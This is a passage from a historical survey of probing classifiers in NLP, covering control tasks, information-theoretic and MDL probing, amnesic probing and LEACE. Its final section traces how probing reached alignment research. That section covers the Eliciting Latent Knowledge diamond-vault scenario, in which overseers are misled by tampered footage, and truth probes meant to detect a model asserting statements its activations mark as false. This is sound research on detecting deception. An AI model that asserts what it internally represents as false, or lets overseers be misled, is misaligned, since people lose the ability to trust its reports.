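|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The MLP with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear probe by a tenth of a percentage point on real parts of speech and by more than 21 points on random labels. Its low selectivity shows that it could have memorised the parts of speech, not that it did. The linear probe is much worse at memorising but does almost as well on the real task, so the extra capacity barely helped there. But even the linear probe learned 71% of the random labels, so using a linear probe evidently does not guarantee that memorising is avoided.

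Cutting the hidden layer to ten units compresses each activation from a vector of 1,024 numbers to ten. This is enough to tell parts of speech apart with almost no loss of accuracy, but it makes learning arbitrary labels for thousands of word types much harder. Hewitt and Liang also got more selective probes by penalising large weights and, for parts of speech, by training on fewer sentences, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate label for each word type.

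Dropout was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, and it failed. It made the linear probe somewhat more selective, but the MLP's control accuracy rose. Dropout sets a random share of the activation's entries to zero at each training step (40% in the table) so that the probe cannot rely on any few of them. People use it to close the gap between a classifier's accuracy on training data and on new data. A probe that memorises word types has little gap to close, because the same words appear in the new data with the same labels. Word identity is probably also spread over many entries, so a large probe can still recognise a word when some of them are missing.

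The difference between 4.5 and 4.1 is too small to mean much in any case, because selectivity subtracts one measured accuracy from another and both contain error. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the guaranteed margin of error for such a difference is twice as wide as for a single accuracy. In the formula used there, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so a researcher needs four times as many examples to get the same margin as for a single accuracy.

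The linear probe's advantage was less clear on dependency edge prediction, a harder task than part-of-speech tagging. Here the probe has to find the word that a given word attaches to in the grammatical tree. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word type one of three fixed behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the activations of two words through a single table of weights, scored 89.0% on real trees and 82.4% on the control. The MLP did better on the control than on real trees, scoring 93.0% against 92.3%. Even after Hewitt and Liang adjusted both kinds of probe for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers was more accurate than the bilinear probe, at 92.8% against 91.0%. They concluded that ELMo encodes some information about trees in a form that a bilinear probe cannot read, and that an MLP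 may then be the better choice.

### Which layer of ELMo encodes parts of speech?

Several studies had found that probes on ELMo's first layer tag parts of speech more accurately than probes on its second, which could suggest that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But probes on the second layer are more selective. The table shows results for the linear probe on both layers and on an untrained network that receives the same word vectors as ELMo. The control accuracies are calculated from the other two columns.

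| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer leads by 0.6 points in accuracy but trails by 5.4 in selectivity. It is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify each word from it, and a word's identity helps a great deal in predicting its part of speech. This alone may explain the first layer's higher accuracy. The Stanford NLP post adds that the result does not confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question".

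Selectivity also changes the comparison with the untrained network. An MLP probe's accuracy was 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, which alone would suggest that training had contributed nothing. But its selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer, and Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer must rely on something the network learned. That inference is too strong for the MLP, which still predicted 88.2% of the random labels correctly from the second layer and so could have used word identity for most of its answers.

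Hewitt and Liang report that, on dependency edges, the bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. This contradicts their statement that probes on the second layer were more selective in every comparison.

### The case for the strongest probe

Within months, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They define the aim of probing as estimating how much information the activation R contains about the tag T:

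I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, without the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to the correct tag, can't fall below H(T | R) except through sampling error. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation holds about the tag, and a better probe gives a higher, more accurate bound. For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits and a deep MLP on the activations of a multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations held at least 3.38 bits about the tag.

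Pimentel and colleagues argue that a probe can learn to predict a property from an activation only if the activation contains information about it. They therefore consider the question of whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task a false dichotomy.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a probe needs the sentence to label it correctly. In a control task the word has the same label everywhere, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging a test of context. A lookup table with no learned weights can solve it by returning the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising when people learn much of a language, such as the meanings of its words, by memory. The point about ambiguity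 is correct, but it matters little for a task meant only to measure memorising. The point about human learning concerns what the network has memorised, whereas Hewitt and Liang worried about facts that the probe learns from its own labelled examples.

The two sides also interpreted the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the MLP often tagged "Systems" in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the Treebank tags as singular. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate clues, the plural ending and the capital letter, into a distinction that ELMo did not make. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so a simpler probe would mislead researchers more often.

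Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy with the same mathematics. A probe's loss has three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from p, the best possible probabilities given the activation. It is zero for a perfect probe and positive for any other. Since H(T) is fixed, the loss can be low because the activation contains a lot of information about T or because the probe has learned to use that information well. These are Hewitt and Liang's two explanations, and the loss alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

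Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their position: a perfect probe's score would reflect English rather than BERT. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, and two different sentences will almost never produce identical activations, so the activations of a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would find the same amount in any network that loses no information, even one with random weights. The researchers conclude that the interesting quantity is how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave others to define it. Control tasks were already a rough attempt to measure this, because they compare probes by what they can do without help from anything the network has learned about grammar.

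### Control functions

As an alternative to random labels, Pimentel and colleagues keep the real labels and remove information from the activation. A control function c does this, and the gain is the difference it makes:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

The main experiment replaced each word's BERT activation with a fastText vector, which is the same in every sentence, so the gain measures what BERT's use of context adds to knowing the word. For English parts of speech, the loss was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or about 4% of the total uncertainty. Five of the eleven languages tested had a positive gain, with Korean the highest at 9%. On labelling the grammatical relation between two words, for which context matters more, the gain was positive in every language but was at most 12%.

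The true gain cannot be negative, since processing an activation adds no information, but the estimate was below zero for six languages, including −0.13 bits for Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, with which the probes learned the information more easily from fastText vectors than from BERT's. So even with the strongest probes they could train, the results depended on how easily the information could be extracted as well as how much there was.

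*Conditional probing* (2021) refines probing by measuring only the information that an activation adds to a baseline. One probe receives the baseline vector and the activation, and the other receives the same baseline with zeros in place of the activation. The first probe can do better only if the activation supplies something the baseline lacks. If the baseline already identifies the word, the comparison doesn't count the word's identity as information added by the activation.

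Zhu and Rudzicz found that selectivity and gain should lead to nearly the same choice of probe if researchers measure both by loss instead of accuracy. The error in each measure is a difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control, and the two errors differ only by terms that Zhu and Rudzicz consider irrelevant. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activation. Hewitt and Liang's labels violate this assumption because they depend on the word type, which can usually be inferred from the activation. The violation doesn't affect the choice between probes on a single layer, because the activation contains the same information whichever probe is used. It could affect comparisons between layers that preserve word identity to different degrees.

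Zhu and Rudzicz's experimental evidence is much weaker than their derivation. They trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and compared how the two criteria ranked them. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. That comparison shows that all these rankings are unstable. Belinkov later reported that the two criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, but only the theoretical claim is well supported.

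### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a definition of the effort it takes to extract a property. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations of a text, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had the same probe, and it gave the correct label a probability p, she could send that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.07 bits at p = 0.95. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it to him.

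The online code includes that cost indirectly. Alice sends a first batch of labels without a probe. Both then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next batch, train again on everything, and continue to the end. Take eight words, each labelled noun or verb, with invented probabilities:

| Batch | Real task: probability of correct label | Bits | Control task: probability of correct label | Bits |
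|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 words | 0.5 (no probe yet) | 2.0 | 0.5 (no probe yet) | 2.0 |
| Next 2 words | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Last 4 words | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Total | | 2.9 | | 6.1 |

The two probes may be equally accurate once they have trained on all eight labels. The real labels still take fewer bits to send, because nouns have similar activations and the probe needs only a few examples to find the pattern. The control-task probe has to learn each word's label separately.

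The variational code includes the probe directly in the message length. Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels, using fewer bits for a weight whose exact value makes little difference. Training to minimise the total length also removes units the probe does not need. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each shrank to 55 and 35 units for real parts of speech, and to 272 and 260 for random labels.

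Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with this larger probe. The table gives test accuracy in percent and the length of the online code in thousands of bits. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors before the model adds any context.

| ELMo layer | Real task: accuracy | Control task: accuracy | Real task: code length | Control task: code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
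| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took almost twice as many bits to encode. Across ten probe settings on that layer, the code was always shorter for the real task, while accuracy was higher for the real task in only two. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech test, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Accuracy on the first layer fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code grew by about half, from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

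Of the two layers that Hewitt and Liang had compared, the first has the shorter code, at 96 against 115. This ranking matches the one by raw accuracy and reverses the one by selectivity. Voita and Titov do not subtract the control task result, so the first layer still benefits from making word identity easy to access. The word vectors of layer 0 alone compress the labels almost thirtyfold, so a short code can come largely from recognising words. Code length is a more stable measure of how easily a probe can predict a property, but it does not show which information the probe uses.

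*Pareto Probing* (2020), another response, recommends training many probes instead of looking for one correct probe. It plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keeps the probe unless another is both simpler and more accurate. One set of activations is then clearly better than another only if it allows higher accuracy at every level of complexity.

### Random labels and pretrained networks

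Hewitt and Liang had said that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this is misleading. They turned each probing task into a question for the language model GPT-2, without a separate classifier. They placed 200 trainable vectors in front of the text, left the model's weights unchanged, and read the answer from its next-token prediction.

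Their method looked very selective by the older test, a comparison with random weights. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the prompt scored 13.1% on parts of speech, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while an MLP probe scored 47.9% and a linear probe 38.8%. With the pretrained GPT-2, the prompt was the most accurate of the three, at 94.3%. But it was the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's test, scoring 74.5% on the control task, against 69.6% for the MLP and 48.8% for the linear probe.

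Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the random GPT-2. The prompt's accuracy fell to 7.7%, the MLP's to 45.7% and the linear probe's to 35.8%. If control accuracy measured only the probe, it should not have depended so heavily on the network. Hewitt and Liang's results also suggest this, since their linear probe's control accuracy varied from 65% to 76% depending on the activations it was given. They had relied on that variation to compare ELMo's layers.

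The two tests disagree because they measure different abilities. Running a method on a random network measures what it can learn without pretraining, while a control task measures whether it can attach arbitrary labels to words when it has good activations. The prompt learns little from a random network but is good at attaching arbitrary labels, probably because its vectors influence the computation in every layer and can use what the pretrained model already computes to recognise and sort words. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the network, and researchers have to measure it again when they change either.

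### Properties of whole sentences

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, because they measure how well a probe memorises word types, and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. The control datasets that Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy proposed in 2021 cover sentences, but they control what the network learns in training instead of what the probe can memorise.

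Control tasks are hard to apply to whole sentences because they require structure, meaning that the units being labelled must occur in both the training and the test data so that a probe can benefit from memorising their labels. Words recur often, but most sentences occur only once. If each sentence had its own random label, a probe could learn every label in training and would still score at chance on new sentences. Researchers could attach the random label to something that does recur, such as the topic of the sentence or its first word. They would then have to guess which feature the probe might exploit, and a probe that passed the test could still have relied on a different one.

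## 2018 to 2022: whether the model uses what a probe finds

Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise labels, but they do not show whether the network uses the property that the probe predicts. Belinkov says that early probing studies largely assumed that it did. From 2018, researchers began to test this assumption by changing activations and observing the effect on the network's predictions.

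### Correcting an LSTM in mid-sentence

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in *Under the Hood*. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", although the singular noun "cabinet" is closer. The model, an existing two-layer LSTM, passed a test sentence if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

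The researchers trained diagnostic classifiers to predict from the LSTM's internal state whether the main verb was singular or plural. The best classifier used the upper layer's memory cell, which carries information from word to word. This classifier was right 91% of the time on sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one, and 65% of the time on sentences where the wrong verb got the higher probability. The gap was already there at the subject, before any misleading noun, so the LSTM had probably stored the subject's number badly from the start.

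Giulianelli and colleagues therefore stopped the LSTM just after the subject and moved its state slightly, so that the classifier's prediction came closer to the correct answer. For a logistic probe with weights w and output p, the change is

h′ = h + η(y − p)w

where y is the correct label, 0 or 1, and η sets the size of the step (0.5 in this experiment). The tense probe with weights (2, −1) and constant −1 wrongly gave "He leaves", at (2, 2), a 0.73 probability of being past tense. One step moves that activation to about (1.27, 2.37), and the probability falls to 0.30.

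The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence from its altered state. Its accuracy on agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the words with random ones of the same type, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unaltered LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the change, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability, while its predictions for the words in between hardly changed.

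Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that diagnostic classifiers can pick up features that the LSTM actually uses. Their experiment supports this, since a change along the classifier's direction altered the choice of a verb several words later. But they supplied the correct answer for every sentence, and about two thirds of the errors remained. The result shows that the LSTM responds to added information about number, but not how it would perform without that information.

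### Removing what a probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT's activations to test whether the model uses it. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, for example, its predictions should get worse without that information. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had developed in *Null It Out*, mainly to remove gender bias from word vectors.

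The method trains a linear probe and then subtracts from each activation the part that lies along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Here w · h is the weighted sum without its constant. The result is the closest vector to h for which that sum is zero. For the tense probe, w · w is 5, and the six example sentences change as follows:

| Sentence | Past tense? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
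| They sang | yes | (3, 2) | (1.4, 2.8) |
| She walked | yes | (2, 1) | (0.8, 1.6) |
| He left | yes | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| He leaves | no | (2, 2) | (1.2, 2.4) |
| They sing | no | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| She walks | no | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) |

All six activations now lie on the line h₂ = 2h₁, and the old probe gives them all the same score, −1. A new probe can use only the position along the line, where the two tenses overlap. Its best threshold classifies four of the six correctly, compared with three for guessing.

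In a real network, one projection is seldom enough, because other directions also carry some of the property. The researchers therefore train a new probe on the projected activations, project out its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common class. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so a single matrix can do the whole job. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes it as

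P = I − (R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ)

where I leaves a vector unchanged and Rᵢ extracts the part of it that probe i reads. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would move every sentence to (0, 0). That would remove tense along with everything else the activations contained.

Elazar and colleagues used two controls to detect this kind of damage. They removed the same number of random directions and compared the loss in word prediction performance. They also restored the missing labels by attaching a learned vector for each label to the activation and retraining the output layer. If word prediction recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

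The main experiment removed six properties from BERT's final layer. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal. The table gives percentages except in the second column.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest class | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
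| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries quite well, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Removing the other four properties did more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) between a probe's accuracy for a property and how much removing that property hurt word prediction. But with only six properties, the test could have detected only a near-perfect correlation.

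The ranking of the properties is also unreliable. Damage increases exactly in line with the number of directions removed, and that number depends heavily on how many classes the property has. For grammatical relations, the method deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.8%. Elazar and colleagues recognise the problem and avoid claiming that one property matters more than another.

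The breakdown by word class is more convincing. When the word was hidden from BERT, removing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT also began to predict content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and". One would expect such a specific pattern if BERT had lost its information about word class, but not from a general loss of accuracy.

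### Opposite conclusions

Belinkov contrasts the two studies. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can identify features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that they do not always do so. Both conclusions can be true, and a single example is enough to establish either one. Four of the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested appeared to matter.

The designs also favoured different answers. Giulianelli and colleagues chose a property that verb agreement requires, the subject's number, and measured the effect on sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues measured the effect on word prediction in general. Their phrase-boundary result came from the final layer, and BERT may have finished using the information by then. When they removed the boundaries from earlier layers in the version with hidden words, the loss was largest in the middle layers,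 though still small.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the removals in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that the size of the effects depended greatly on the method. In these repeats, iterative projection removed up to 779 directions in total, and for two of the three properties, removing random directions reduced accuracy more. For fine-grained parts of speech, accuracy was 14.6% after iterative projection and 4.9% after random projections. This comparison provides very little evidence because BERT has only 768 dimensions.

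They then tried two methods that remove only one direction per class. Mean projection, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had proposed for removing gender bias, uses the difference between the average activation of a class and the average of the rest. *LEACE* (2023) calculates a projection that provably removes all linear information about the property. Word-prediction accuracy started at 94.1%, and the percentages after removal were:

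| Property | Iterative projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

Removing random directions, in the same number as these two methods removed, left accuracy above 93%. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but most of the loss in the original experiment came from damage to other information. The loss from removing grammatical relations falls from 87 points to between 7 and 15.

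One of the original findings about layers has held up. Probes could read coarse parts of speech from every layer of BERT with over 80% accuracy, but removing that information did by far the most damage at layer 11 of 12. *LEACE* also found the effect concentrated there, although linear probes do best on earlier layers. The layer where a property is easiest to read is evidently not a reliable guide to where the model uses it.

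### Training a network that cannot use the property

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) addressed the question by controlling the training data. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a large collection of sentence pairs, they kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this control dataset, so it cannot help a network choose the right answer. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

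For comparison, they trained the same networks on ordinary data of the same size and probed both versions for the missing property. These are the probe accuracies, in percent, for an LSTM that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training data | Control dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

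Across four network designs, no gap exceeded 2.6 points, so a probe gives nearly the same reading whether or not the property could have helped the network with its task.

Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random word vectors, the tense probe's accuracy on the averaging LSTM fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Accuracy was still almost the same with the control dataset (63.1%) as with ordinary data (63.8%). The networks had learned a little about tense from the task even when tense was useless for it.

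This last comparison has a weakness, because a parser selected the sentences. On another dataset, the parser's tense labels matched the standard ones only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the control data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. They trained an LSTM to judge whether two strings started with the same letter, and inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. A probe identified the strings containing a c well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. The probe's accuracy fell when they gave the LSTM a smaller hidden state, but the LSTM's accuracy on the task stayed the same. A network with spare capacity may therefore keep information it does not use.

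Control datasets do not reveal whether a particular network uses tense, however. That still takes an intervention.

### Deleting one direction is not enough

Many later researchers shortened amnesic probing to a single step, in which they delete the probe's direction, run the model, and measure how much worse it performs. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that this cannot show whether a model needs the information, because the information is usually still there after the deletion.

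Deleting the direction a probe reads can mislead a researcher. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that direction gives (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second entry. If the network's later layers use the first entry, performance collapses even though the activation still contains y. If they use the second, performance stays the same even though the network depends on y.

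Jiang trained 60 small networks with five architectures on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones, combining permutations of three objects, and counting open brackets. After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, iterative projection indicated that the networks used what the probe had found. In nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task, it removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting equally many random directions removed at most 4%. Deleting only the first direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%, which by itself would suggest that they hardly used what the probe had found.

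The evidence is less clear for bracket counting, where the procedure always removed the maximum of 100 directions from activations with only 128 entries. Removing that many random directions also lowered performance by 31% to 64%. On the other tasks, the procedure often reached the limit before the probe fell to chance. In one network, removing 23 directions was enough to reduce the probe to chance, but the network still solved the task perfectly well, so information a probe can read is not always necessary for the task.

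Jiang's main point follows from the reason Ravfogel and colleagues gave for repeating the projection, but the practical advice is new and takes little effort to follow. After any deletion, researchers should train a fresh probe, and if it still finds the property, they should draw no conclusion about whether the model needs that property. The same advice applies to tests that delete a single truth direction from a language model.

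However, the failure of a newly trained linear probe does not show that the information is gone. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gendered words from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP still reached 85%. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) found remaining gender information without training a second probe. After they applied a method for removing gender bias from BERT's vectors, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, but words with the same stereotype still clustered together. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.64 to 0.60.

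### What a careful probing study reports

Belinkov's 2021 review brings these criticisms together with the earlier ones about memorising and baselines. It does not expect every study to run every check, because the checks depend on the claim. A study that only asks whether a property is readable does not need an intervention, for example. Arranged as a list, its advice is that a careful study should report:

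1. Baselines and an upper bound. The lower comparison can be the most common label, simpler word vectors or a network with random weights. The upper one can be human performance, the best published system or a classifier trained directly on the input.
2. A control that suits the property. Control tasks work for properties of words, and control datasets can also handle properties of whole sentences.
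3. The probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. *Pareto Probing* argues that a researcher who optimises only one of the two can easily get a good but meaningless result. Where the question is how easily a probe can extract the property, code length is a suitable measure.
4. An intervention, if the study claims that the model uses the property. The later experiments show that this also requires a comparison with random directions and a fresh probe after any deletion.
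5. Results on more than one dataset. A dataset is an imperfect stand-in for a task, and Belinkov found that few researchers had examined how the choice of data affects a probe's results.
6. A definition of the property, along with the model, the probe and the data used to train each. Researchers have to choose the property in advance, so they tend to test what they already expect to matter and what existing datasets happen to label.

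## 2021 to 2024: how probing reached alignment research, and the search for truth without labels

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Starting in 2022, they trained probes to find out whether a language model's activations show that a statement is false even when the model asserts it. They may not have taken the method from NLP, since at least three other lines of work could have led to it, and the early papers mostly cite those or Alain and Bengio.

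### Three other possible ancestors

In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center published "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". The report's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows one. The system may represent the theft internally, because the theft affects what it has to predict, but a person watching the footage would think the diamond was safe. The report poses the problem of how to train a second program, the reporter, to tell from the system's internal state whether the diamond is there.

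People can label only the cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that describes what happened gives the same answers as one that describes what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two differ only when the footage is misleading, which is when people need the reporter. Gupta and colleagues had encountered a milder form of this problem in 2015, when their classifier predicted calling codes by using geographic information in word vectors. The Alignment Research Center's report gave alignment researchers a reason to read activations, but it was theoretical work on worst cases and didn't explain how to build a classifier.

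Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced for image networks in 2018, come much closer to a step-by-step method. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of stripes and unrelated pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell them apart from one layer's activations. The classifier's weights give a direction for "striped". The researcher then calculates the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra score. Kim and colleagues also repeated the procedure with random pictures in place of the concept pictures, to see what results chance alone would produce.

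The third candidate comes from NLP, though not from probing. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", repeated this for other gendered pairs, and found that the differences were similar. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, gave them a single gender direction. They removed it from the vectors of words like "programmer" to make them less biased. Ravfogel and colleagues later developed iterative projection for the same purpose. Bolukbasi's method doesn't train a classifier, because pairs of words that differ mainly in gender are enough to find the direction.

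### What the early papers cite

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without telling the classifier which statements were true. They call this classifier a probe but cite no source for the idea, neither Alain and Bengio nor any of the NLP probing studies. They credit "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" with posing a similar problem, and note in an appendix that one of their secondary methods is similar in spirit to Bolukbasi's. They probably still knew of probing in NLP, because one of the four authors, Dan Klein, is a prominent NLP researcher.

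Three later papers on the same problem do cite a source for probes, Alain and Bengio, and all three cite the Alignment Research Center's report for the problem. The papers are Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues' *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), and Laurito, Maiya and colleagues' *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). None of them cites Hewitt and Liang, Belinkov's review or the 2018 paper on concept activation vectors.

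This line of work took its problem from alignment theory and, judging by the papers that cite a source for probing, its method from computer vision. Citations are imperfect evidence, because by 2022 linear probes were familiar enough to use without citing a source, and a researcher could easily have found Alain and Bengio through an NLP paper. The lack of citations to Hewitt and Liang is stronger evidence, since anyone who learned probing from the NLP literature after 2019 would probably have come across control tasks. But these are only four papers, all about finding truth with few or no labels, and researchers who trained truth probes on labelled statements may have read more widely.

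*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) offers a history that would explain the pattern. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations. Chris Olah first used the term in public in 2020, while studying image networks at OpenAI, to distinguish his approach from methods that highlight important pixels. His group turned to language models in 2021. By then NLP researchers had been analysing neural language models for about five years, and had had their own workshop since 2018 and a conference track since 2020.

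According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers did not engage with that community, and they often reinvented its methods and repeated its debates. They give probes as one example, writing that recent linear probes, including those for truth, inherit many of the criticisms of the older ones, such as the lack of causal evidence. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability tend to begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe both belong to the NLP side and count their own papers as part of its tradition, so their account is not neutral, but the four reference lists fit it well.

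### Researchers who worked in both fields

The two communities had more people in common than the citations suggest. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas co-wrote the paper on concept activation vectors, which studied concepts in image models. In 2019 they worked with Been Kim and others on a study of BERT's geometry that built on Hewitt and Manning's structural probe for grammar. They also co-wrote *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which used probes to find where a language model represents truthfulness and then shifted its activations there.

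Other researchers came from linguistic probing. Ravfogel and Ryan Cotterell co-wrote *LEACE* with Nora Belrose, who also co-wrote the "Quirky" paper. Ravfogel had led the work on iterative projection, and Cotterell had co-written Pimentel and colleagues' case for the strongest probe. Yanai Elazar, the first author of *Amnesic Probing*, worked with Belrose, Mallen and Laurito in 2024 on another method for eliciting knowledge. Belinkov co-wrote a 2024 paper, led by Hadas Orgad, on probing language models for signs that their answers were wrong.

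These collaborations on truth all appeared after Burns and colleagues' paper. They help explain how techniques such as concept removal reached safety research, but not how safety researchers first came to use probes. The people who might have brought probing to safety research earlier are Klein, Wattenberg and Viégas. Wattenberg and Viégas came to probing through work on images.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

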